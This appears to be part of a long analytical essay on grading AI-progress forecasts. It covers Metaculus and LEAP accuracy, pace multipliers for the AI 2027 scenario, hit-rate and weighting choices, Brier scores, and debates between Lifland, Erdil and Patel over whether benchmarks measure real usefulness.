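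These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the tournament is good evidence against a strong link and weak evidence against a modest one. The tournament's mix of subjects makes a link with AI risk especially hard to detect, because skill at predicting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgement about AI. The organisers will have a better test in 2030, when the next set of questions resolves.

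### The conventional pattern before ChatGPT

The conventional wisdom that Cotra mentions has some support in older data. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a set of questions on AI progress from Metaculus and offered prize money for accuracy. Of 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. They fell into four kinds:

- scores on AI benchmarks
- computing power, such as how much a dollar's worth of graphics chips could do
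- the number of new papers in parts of machine learning
- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested whether Metaculus' combined forecast tended to overestimate or underestimate progress. For each question, he found the result's percentile in the forecast. If Metaculus gave a 90% chance that a benchmark score would be below 70%, and the score was 70%, the result was at the 90th percentile. For an unbiased forecaster, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. A cluster near 100 would mean that progress was usually faster than predicted.

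Prieto found no bias across all the questions together, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, where results tended to fall at high percentiles of their forecasts. Their forecasts for computing power and papers were too high, and results there tended to fall at low percentiles. Forecasts for economic indicators were also slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain.

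When forecasts were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. If forecasts are well calibrated, results should fall between a forecast's 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below its 10th. In this tournament, more results fell below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th.

Prieto doubts how much some of these targets had to do with AI. The questions on computing power drew partly on a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and a six-month count of papers may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they cover a period when few people were paying for AI chatbots.

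Other forecasters at the time also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, professional forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57.1% by June 2022. It rose to 67.5%, 1.8 times the expected gain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in his follow-up contest for 2023 underestimated progress again.

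### Forecasts for 2026

Todd's October 2026 comparison provides more recent results. He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own forecasts with those of other experts, superforecasters and the public. The results below were the latest available when he wrote, except for LEAP's coding question, which also draws on another source.

| Target | Forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|
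| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026; Todd: 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most groups: 3 to 3.5 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
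| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | More than $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The largest errors were on the two benchmarks. Todd was more optimistic than most panellists about FrontierMath, but AI nearly reached the score he forecast for 2030 more than three years early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, about five years early. Revenue passed the superforecasters' forecast only about half a year early.

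Measured in time, the benchmark errors were several times larger than the revenue error. But measuring in time penalizes the benchmark forecasts more, because people who expect slow progress predict a nearly flat line, on which a small error in the score becomes an error of years. The coding result also rests on only 15 problems, according to a commenter on the Institute's post, so GPT-5.2's 33% means that it solved five. Todd gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems on a set that size.

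Todd attributes his errors partly to the trend he chose. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also thought in percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 4% looked small even though the score had doubled.

Todd's results for the time horizon, the share of work done with AI, and revenue were within his ranges or seemed likely to end the year there. His other two results, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, fell outside. AI Digest's respondents showed the opposite pattern a year earlier, with their best coverage on benchmarks and their worst on revenue. Five ranges from one person are weak evidence, and Todd judged some of them before the year was over.

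In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and AI companies' leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders expected to happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. Experts also did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but this order does not hold for every target. On the time horizon, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters expected slightly more progress than experts by the end of 2026.

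Nearly everyone was right about GDP and employment, so the same people who expected too little from benchmarks and revenue did not underestimate everything.

### Which patterns recurred

The table shows the direction of the errors in the four comparisons. "Too low" means the forecasts were below the result.

| Forecasts | Benchmarks | Economic outcomes | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, resolved by 2023 | Too low | Slightly too high, possibly by chance | Computing power and number of papers too high |
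| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, resolved by 2025 | Too low | | Climate technology too high |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Mixed, close on average | Revenue too low | Public concern too high |
| LEAP forecasts compared by Todd | Too low | Revenue too low; right about GDP and jobs | Share of work done with AI too low |

Forecasters most often err by underestimating benchmark scores, and AI Digest's respondents are the exception. The LEAP forecasts suggest that this reflects who the respondents were, not that benchmarks became easier to predict in 2025. AI Digest's respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, answering at least seven months later and more optimistic than most of his panel, expected 32% on the same benchmark by the end of 2026. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030, and the group was about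 right on benchmarks, while more typical experts remained too cautious.

Revenue looks different, because both kinds of group underestimated it. The bullish respondents to AI Digest's survey gave forecasts that were too low by almost half, and superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 were too low even with better starting figures. This is the main reason to think revenue was hard to predict in general, not only for people with a particular view of AI.

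Economic forecasts have gone from slightly too high in the Metaculus tournament to much too low. Some of this reversal may come from the choice of indicator. The tournament asked about the market value of large technology companies, which depends on interest rates and on businesses that have little to do with AI. Nobody in the tournament forecast the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic, which was negligible at the time, so the older results don't show whether people used to overestimate how much customers would pay for AI.

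Epoch AI suggests that respondents did worse on real-world outcomes because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That fits the revenue question, where the starting figure was months old. It fits the public concern question less well, since respondents had a monthly poll showing figures below 0.5% and the median still rose to 2%.

### How much a few correlated results can establish

The five benchmark questions in AI Digest's survey were not five separate tests of how well people forecast benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 421 AI model configurations on twelve benchmarks. (The survey also happened to have 421 respondents.) A single underlying factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common, and about 60% after Zhu adjusted for the models' release dates. A year of unusually fast progress would therefore tend to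 push most benchmark scores above their forecasts.

If every pair of forecast errors has a correlation of ρ, then n questions give about as much information on average bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five questions and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.5. With 20 questions it is still only 1.6, and it can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many benchmarks the organisers add. Zhu's figures describe differences between models and not errors in forecasts, so 0.6 is only an illustration. The practical lesson is that asking about more benchmarks in the same year adds much less than asking again in another year.

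More respondents would not solve this problem either, because there would still be only one revenue figure for 2025. A single surprise, such as the success of coding agents, could account for most of the error. Binksmith and colleagues found that people who gave high answers on one question tended to do so on most of the others, so respondents' forecasts were also linked to one another.

The evidence that people systematically underestimate AI revenue therefore comes from two annual results, for 2025 and 2026. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low each year, two underestimates in a row would happen by chance a quarter of the time. Five in a row would happen about 3% of the time and be much harder to dismiss as luck, but five annual results will not be available until the end of 2029.

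## Combining many outcomes into one grade

When a forecaster predicts benchmarks, revenue, computing power and public opinion, the grader has a separate result for each. Readers usually want one number, such as "65% of the predicted pace" or "right half the time". To produce it, the grader must decide which forecasts to include, how to score each one, how much weight to give it, and what to do with forecasts that nobody can settle yet. Each decision can change the grade even if the forecasts and outcomes stay the same.

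In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. This estimate is based on 15 numerical forecasts. The project also reviewed the scenario's text and judged most of it to be on pace, but those judgements do not affect the 65%.

### The pace multiplier

The project gives each numerical forecast a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule, 2 means twice as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. For a single outcome, we can write

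pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time the world took to reach it,

with both times counted from 3 April 2025, when the project published the scenario.

In the scenario, for example, the value of the leading AI company reached $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025 and reached $500 billion in October. If we use the end of June and the middle of October, the rise took 88 days in the scenario and 195 in reality, so the pace was 88/195 = 0.45. The project's own figure was 0.44, according to a comment by its researcher Eli Lifland on the blog Second Thoughts. The exact days matter a lot this early, since other days in June and October would give anything from 0.28 to 0.49.

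Some forecasts predict a level for a date, and the actual level turns out lower. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Dividing the actual score by the predicted one shows that AI reached 88% of the predicted level. This makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because AI had already scored 72% when the project made the forecast. The pace multiplier instead divides the actual gain by the predicted gain. If the scenario's path was a straight line, the pace was 2.5/13 = 0.19.

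*AI 2027* projected a score on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld for August 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) reports that an AI agent beat that score on 3 October, by choosing among ten attempts. Under hit-or-miss grading, a strict grader would mark the projection a miss, while one who ignored the date would mark it a hit. Under the pace method, the projection scores at least 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intended day in August.

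Arithmetic averages of pace multipliers can contradict each other, depending on whether the grader averages speeds or durations. If one outcome moves twice as fast as predicted and another moves half as fast, the average speed is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 times the prediction, so progress looks 25% faster than predicted. But the average duration is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 times the prediction, so progress also seems to take 25% longer. The geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1 for both speeds and durations.

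### Weighting by category or by item

The project sorted its 15 forecasts into categories, summarised each category, and then combined the categories. The result was between 58% and 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians. Weighting the 15 forecasts equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The gap arises because seven of the 15 forecasts are about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. Suppose those seven had an average pace of exactly 1. For all 15 to average 0.75, the other eight must have averaged

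(15 × 0.75 − 7) / 8 = 0.53.

If computing power had a fifth of the weight instead of nearly half, the overall average would fall to about 0.62.

The project prefers categories because it is mainly uncertain about how capable AI will become with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capability directly. Correlation is another reason, because by the formula in the previous section, seven forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide only about as much information as one and a half independent ones. The choice also lowered the grade of the project's own scenario, so it is very unlikely that the project made it to look good.

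However, weighting by category can give a single poor measurement a lot of influence. The forecast about how much AI speeds up AI research scored only 0.17, mainly because of the project's revised starting estimate, and Lifland calls that score "more of an educated guess". Very low scores like this one also pull the mean of the 15 forecasts below their median, since the median doesn't depend on how far behind the slowest items are.

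The weights matter because the project uses the grade to revise its expectations. In *AI 2027*, AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. Dividing the scenario's timings by the grade gives new dates. The project published the dates for a grade of 65%, and the same arithmetic gives the dates for the other grades.

| Pace | How the project obtained it | New dates for the 2027 events |
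|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest result by category | Spring 2028 to the end of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline estimate | Late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| 75% | Mean of 15 forecasts | Mid-2027 to late 2028 |
| 84% | Median of 15 forecasts | Spring 2027 to mid-2028 |

The choice of average therefore moves the start of this period by almost a year. All four rows are based on a constant pace. The project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved its 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

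### Which predicted path to use

A pace multiplier also depends on which predicted path it is measured against. METR's 80% time horizon scored 1.04 against a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but 0.66 against the path on an erroneous graph the project had published. The 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast because readers saw that path, while the 1.04 is more useful for judging the model behind the scenario.

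The choice of path would move the overall grade by 2.5 percentage points if this were one of 15 equally weighted forecasts, and by 7.6 points if it were one of five equally weighted categories.

The scenario is also faster than its writers' median forecasts, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in a later note to *AI 2027*. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project, but the scenario has one in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If one arrived during 2030, 57 to 69 months after publication, progress would have been 0.33 to 0.40 times as fast as in the scenario.

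At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach that milestone well before Lifland's median date. A multiplier below 1 shows that the scenario was too fast, but it does not show that its writers were too optimistic. Grading the writers would require scoring their stated probabilities.

### Why the grade rose during 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics it used and how it combined them. Kokotajlo used about 75% when he updated his own forecast.

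A pace multiplier measured from the start of a scenario responds slowly to a change of speed. At the end of 2025, about nine months in, the average pace since publication was 65%, so the world had covered 5.9 months of the scenario. By August 2026, about 16 months in, the average was 75%, so it had covered 12 months. It therefore covered 6.1 months of the scenario in those seven months, a pace of nearly 90%. Graders who want to know the current speed should also report the pace since the last grading.

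Some of the increase may have come from changes to the list of forecasts. In August the project dropped its mid-2025 benchmark forecasts and its late-2025 forecasts about computing power. It left out a forecast about the computing budget of China's largest AI company because it had too little data. It also split the research speed-up into two items, one for public models and one for internal models.

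Dropping old forecasts is reasonable if the aim is to measure recent progress, but it can raise the grade even when nothing about AI has changed. Suppose five equally weighted categories average 0.65 and one of them scores 0.19, as the SWE-bench forecast did. Dropping that category raises the average to 0.77. A grader can avoid the problem by publishing two figures, one for the original list and one for the current list.

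The project's largest error in August was on public awareness of AI, which it had measured with a survey that showed no increase. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A commenter trusted the survey more than this impression, which they said came from an unrepresentative circle of people interested in AI. One of the forecasters agreed that, without other evidence, readers should trust the survey more.

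In the same exchange, the forecaster gave a better argument for leaving the item out, that public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster or slower. Public awareness is relevant to whether *AI 2027* described the world correctly but has little to do with when AI will automate coding, so the two purposes need different lists. Still, the forecaster raised this argument only after the item had scored badly, and excluding it would have made the estimated pace faster. The grade would be easier to trust if the project had fixed the list for each purpose in advance.

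The grade on an individual item can also change quickly. In spring 2026, Lifland judged that the valuation forecast, which had scored 0.44, was about on trend. He relied on share prices from private-company markets, which implied that the leading AI companies were worth around $1 trillion, the scenario's figure for April. A reader preferred published estimates, which put OpenAI at $852 billion. By November, the research speed-up had gone from far behind the scenario to about five months ahead of it.

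### Independent checks of AI 2027

Johannes Haus, a consultant with no connection to the AI Futures Project, runs the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which checks the scenario's claims one by one. It covered 53 predictions in April 2026. Haus uses AI agents to gather evidence and approves every change of verdict himself.

| Status | Number of predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
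| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Haus reports that 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Including the nine untestable predictions in the total in effect treats them as failures. Without them the share is 27 of 44, or 61%. If we also leave out the 13 "emerging" ones, it is 27 of 31, or 87%. None of these percentages is wrong, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

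Haus describes his 51% as broadly in line with the project's 65%, but the two figures measure different things. If every prediction were moving at 65% of its expected pace, none would be on track. If half were moving at exactly the expected pace and half at 30% of it, the average pace would still be 65%, but half would be on track.

His breakdown by subject is more informative than the total because averaging early and late results would hide the differences between subjects. In April, most capability predictions were behind schedule, while those about security and government had often come true early. For example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before a model in the scenario does so.

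By December Haus had expanded the tracker to 66 hypotheses. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that until a few weeks earlier he had estimated progress at about 70% of the scenario's projections. The magazine also checked the scenario itself and found it largely correct on revenue, electricity use by AI, data-centre spending, hacking and coding, but wrong about several social effects, including a 10,000-person protest in Washington against AI. Kokotajlo told the magazine that the scenario "feels roughly on track".

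These checks agree fairly well with the project's grade, so it is unlikely that the project graded itself far too generously. The checks are not fully independent, though, because Haus uses the project's grading as one of his reference points and all the graders rely on many of the same publicly available figures.

### Hit rates

Most public records of AI forecasts simply mark each forecast a hit or a miss. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, so its success rate depends on how much a partial counts.

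| Treatment of partials | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as misses | 48% |
| Count as half a hit | 57% |
| Leave out | 59% |
| Count as hits | 67% |

The State of AI Report publishes the first two figures. The choice matters most for the latest set of ten predictions, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. The success rate for that set is 20% if partials count as misses and 45% if each counts as half a hit, compared with 50% and 60% for the previous set.

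Deciding what counts as partial also takes judgement. The State of AI Report's definition includes "the right trend through the wrong actor". One prediction was that strong results from Apple's research would speed up interest in AI that runs on personal devices. The editors call this their cleanest example of the right trend with the wrong protagonist, yet they list it as a miss. By the published definition it should be a partial. The editors publish a reason for every verdict, so an outsider can notice this and recalculate the half-credit rate, which would rise from 57% to 58%.

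The Apple prediction also shows how extra conditions lower a hit rate. It required Apple to produce strong results, interest in on-device AI to grow, and the first to cause the second. If three independent conditions each have an 80% chance, all three will hold only 51% of the time. A forecaster who wrote "interest in on-device AI will grow" would have done better but told readers less. Another prediction said investment in humanoid robots would decline as companies struggled to find a market. Investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion, so the editors marked it a miss, whether or not the companies were struggling.

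Rare events have a similar effect. The editors point out that most of their predictions concern unusual events, and that someone who always predicted nothing unusual would score well. Suppose ten events each have a 15% chance. A forecaster who says all ten will happen can expect a hit rate of 15%, and one who says none will happen can expect 85%. Getting half of such unlikely predictions right would be impressive. But the State of AI Report's list also includes easier ones, such as one that competitors would fail to weaken the position of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. That prediction was a hit, and it counts as much as the prediction that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI.

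To tell whether a forecaster was skilled or just made easy predictions, graders need to know how likely each event seemed at the time. They could ask a few outsiders to assign a probability to each prediction when it is published, then compare the number of correct predictions with the number expected from those probabilities.

### How selection shapes a record

The State of AI Report at least grades every prediction it makes. The AI Forecast Ledger instead picks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. In September 2026 it listed 11, and five of them had settled, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was the prediction that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

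We can infer little about AI forecasts in general from a success rate of 20% on this list. Suppose people make 80 cautious forecasts, of which 70% come true, and 20 sensational ones, of which 10% come true. The overall success rate is 58%, but a list of only the sensational ones would have a success rate of 10%. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is an extreme case of such selection. It accepts only predictions that have failed or are still open, so its success rate will be zero however well people forecast.

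The archive includes a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the champion in 1997, after 39 years. The prediction was wrong about the date, but grading it "incorrect" would not distinguish it from a prediction of something that never happened. Dividing the predicted time by the actual time gives a pace of 10/39, or 0.26, which preserves that distinction.

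Deadlines also bias the results of a list that is only partly settled. A dramatic claim about 2025 can be scored years before the same claim about 2029, so the first results come mostly from forecasters who expected the fastest progress. The AI Forecast Ledger's success rate will be 64% if all six of its open predictions come true and 9% if none does. The list itself can also change, and an earlier version of the Ledger had 12 predictions on 15 August. Removing an open prediction doesn't change the current success rate but may change the final one.

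The wording of the Ledger's tests also affects its verdicts. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Ledger counts this as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. The number of radiologists in the US rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so the Ledger marks the prediction as missed. A grader who tested the claim about performance would have compared how accurately AI and radiologists read scans.

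### Why a hit rate cannot show calibration

A list of hits and misses is not enough to check calibration, which requires comparing the probabilities forecasters stated with the results. The State of AI Report's predictions had 33 full hits out of 69. If its editors had given every prediction a 50% chance, that record would suggest excellent calibration and give a Brier score of 0.25. If they had given every prediction a 90% chance, the same record would show severe overconfidence and give a score of 0.43.

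*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) avoids this with a format that pairs an easier task with a harder one in each of five subjects, including mathematics and video. It gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, so the expected hit rate is only 50%.

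If AI managed all ten tasks, a hit-or-miss ledger would show a perfect record. The Brier score would be (5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64)/10 = 0.34, which is worse than the score for answering 50% to everything and correctly shows that the author had expected too little. Ten related tasks in one year are too few to measure calibration well. More years would help, but more unlabelled hits and misses would not.

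### When two forecasters swap places

Even when forecasters state probabilities, a grader still has to choose how to weight the outcomes. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer the same ten questions. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject | Questions | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Benchmarks | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
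| Revenue | 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average over questions | | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Average over subjects | | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Ana wins if every question counts equally, and Ben wins if every subject does. If computing power has weight w and the other two subjects share the rest equally, their scores are

Ana: 0.10w + 0.275(1 − w)

Ben: 0.20w + 0.15(1 − w)

These are equal when w is about 0.56, so Ana ranks higher only if computing power gets more than about 56% of the weight. Publishing this figure is more useful than arguing over which average is correct, because readers can decide whether they would give computing power more or less weight than that. If one forecaster were better on all three subjects, no choice of weights could change the ranking, and the grader could report that.

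The same test applies to comparisons of groups. For example, Todd ranks AI experts above superforecasters. That ranking would be better supported if it held under several reasonable weightings of his targets.

### What a grader should publish

An outsider should be able to recalculate the grade and to see what would change it. That requires:

- every forecast the grader considered, in its original wording, with the reason for leaving any out
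- the predicted value or path, and the stated probability if there was one
- the outcome for each forecast, with its source and date
- the score for each forecast, the weights, and the formula that combines them
- the number of unsettled forecasts, and the grade if all of them succeed or all of them fail
- the grade under at least one other reasonable set of weights
- a record of every later change to the list, the scores or the method
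- who did the grading, and whether they made the forecasts

The AI Futures Project links to a spreadsheet of forecasts and outcomes, reports averages by category and by item, and describes changes to its method. The State of AI Report offers its full dataset and never edits a prediction after publication, but it doesn't give probabilities for its predictions.

Graders can also commit in advance to what would change their grades. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for a 2024 essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027, marks three of the essay's claims as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to grade. It specifies what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can check future revisions against a rule the grader wrote before knowing the result.

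## The objection that a target is the wrong metric

Forecasters who score badly often reply that the grader measured the wrong thing. Critics make the same complaint about forecasts that scored well. The argument goes like this:

1. The forecast was about a quantity of interest, such as how soon AI could do most office work.
2. The grader scored it on a target, such as a spreadsheet benchmark.
3. The target can change without the quantity of interest changing.
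4. So we learn little about the forecast from its score.

### Checking the premises

Some forecasts are about the target itself. AI Digest, for example, asked people to predict a score on SWE-bench Verified. Someone who guessed 7 points too high made a 7-point error, regardless of how the benchmark relates to programmers' jobs. The objection is only a reason not to conclude from this error that the same person is also wrong about jobs.

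It is harder to tell what a scenario forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discusses this in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. On the most important points, such as timing, the team tried to write what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the scenario's AIs develop, so a grader who marks that detail wrong has not contradicted the team's view.

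The team also did not always choose the most likely event at each step. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month. The chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%, but a scenario that followed the most likely outcome every month would never include it. A grader therefore needs to know which parts of a scenario its writers would defend as predictions, preferably before the results arrive.

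The third premise is true of almost any target. Payroll jobs can disappear in a recession, and a thermometer reading can rise because somebody is holding the bulb. To reach the conclusion, the objector has to establish the stronger claim that the target would probably have changed by about this much even if the quantity of interest had not.

### Why a target and the quantity of interest come apart

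The target may never have measured the quantity of interest. Researchers call this a problem of validity, and *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes several kinds, using the example of International Mathematical Olympiad problems as a test of reasoning. Content validity is whether the problems cover what reasoning involves, and criterion validity is whether scores on them correlate with scores on other accepted tests. A spreadsheet benchmark that never requires a model to track down a missing invoice has poor content validity for office work. If it also has poor criterion validity, the models that score best on it will be no better than others at running an accounts department.

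Another possibility is that the target was a good measure until people began trying to raise it for its own sake, as Goodhart's law describes. AI companies have strong reasons to raise their benchmark scores. The researcher Beren Millidge, quoted in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points to the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions and model answers in exactly the areas where scores are improving.

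A new test of the same skill, which no company has prepared for, can show how much of a gain on a public benchmark is real. If a model's score rises from 40% to 80% on the benchmark but only from 40% to 50% on the new test, a quarter of the improvement carried over. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* adds that a benchmark's scores can be too high and still put the better model first. Training aimed at the benchmark can make the ranking wrong too, so the new test should be given to several models.

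A target can also lead or lag the quantity of interest. An AI that can keep accounts in 2027 may not be widely used until 2030, because firms have to buy it, check its work and reorganise. In that case the 2027 score is good evidence of how much firms will use it in 2030, but poor evidence of how much they use it in 2027. Anyone who makes this objection should say how long the delay will be, since otherwise they can explain away any missing effect as delayed.

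### Lifland and Erdil on benchmark trends

Two people can expect the same benchmark scores next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher. Lifland thinks benchmark trends are useful evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research, while Erdil gives them much less weight.

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) argues that people who expect AGI within a few years are extending a trend in how impressive AI seems, and that nobody knows how impressive an AI must be to do all remote work. No benchmark measures the ability to do all remote work. Erdil prefers to use revenue, particularly the chipmaker NVIDIA's, and estimates that AI could do all remote work when revenue reaches roughly what remote workers now earn, about $20 trillion a year.

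After changing the target, Erdil still had to choose a growth curve to estimate the date. If NVIDIA's revenue kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualised revenue had grown by about $20 billion every quarter, and at that rate reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years. Erdil expected something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, all seven take seven years without a slowdown and 26 years with Erdil's. His median for the automation of all remote work was about 20 years.

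Lifland thinks AI can score high on a benchmark and still be unable to do the job. In November 2025, he and two other members of the *AI 2027* team wrote an essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world slowly. Both sides agree that there is an important gap between benchmark scores and real-world usefulness, but they disagree about its size. Lifland's side considers some benchmarks, including RE-Bench and METR's software tasks, an important source of evidence on how close AI is to automating AI research.

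The *AI 2027* team changed its preferred measure during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. By August, Lifland and colleagues thought the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" and preferred coding uplift, with revenue as a third method. All three methods gave similar dates, but this is only mildly reassuring because each method supplies one input to the same model of AI progress.

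Lifland's team has therefore adopted a measure closer to Erdil's, though its dates are now further from his. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Later that month Erdil debated Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. That is about five years earlier than his 2025 estimate, even though "full automation" may cover more than remote work.

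The main disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo is over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research without a matching increase in computing power, not over benchmarks. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that this feedback loop will produce an enormous acceleration within three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance to a tenfold acceleration of this kind over a whole decade, so he too has become more open to the idea.

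### Impressive models and useful ones

The best-known version of the objection comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but that their usefulness was growing only at the slower rate people with long timelines expected.

Patel blamed the fact that models have to be trained for each skill beforehand, while people learn a job by doing it. In an essay that June (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and choose clips. He rated the results 5 out of 10 and found that the models, unlike a new employee, did not improve with feedback. He rejected slow adoption as an explanation, arguing that firms hire strangers all the time and so would quickly take on an AI that could learn as a person does.

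Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Patel that benchmarks are poor measures of the ability to do a job. They say a superhuman score on SWE-bench would not mean AI could start replacing software engineers. But they put much more weight than Patel does on slow adoption, because they think new technologies spread only as fast as organisations can adapt to them. They expect people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

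If a company released a model that could learn on the job, Patel would expect firms to adopt it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect worries about safety and reliability to hold it back, possibly for decades in the most sensitive uses. The AI Futures Project sides with Patel in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

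Fast revenue growth is the main evidence against the idea that usefulness is growing slowly. The annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that models were becoming useful faster than either camp had predicted. Patel expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached a combined $105 billion by August 2026.

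Patel also argued that customers would spend trillions on models as capable as knowledge workers, but that revenue was four orders of magnitude too low. That overstated the gap. Compared with Erdil's $20 trillion, revenue at the end of 2025 was too low by a factor of about 660, which is less than three orders of magnitude. By August 2026 the factor was about 190.

Revenue does not show that models have learned to do whole jobs. Much of the growth came from coding, where customers can check the work quickly, and AI could earn a great deal there while remaining bad at everything else. We also cannot extrapolate the growth very far. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was at one point growing at an annualised 8,400%, which would have taken it past the world economy in 2028. Growth had slowed by the third quarter. The revenue figures are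 good evidence against Patel's claim about the past, but weak evidence about whether AI will soon automate most work.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought it was probably most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of AI's results in mathematics and the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research.

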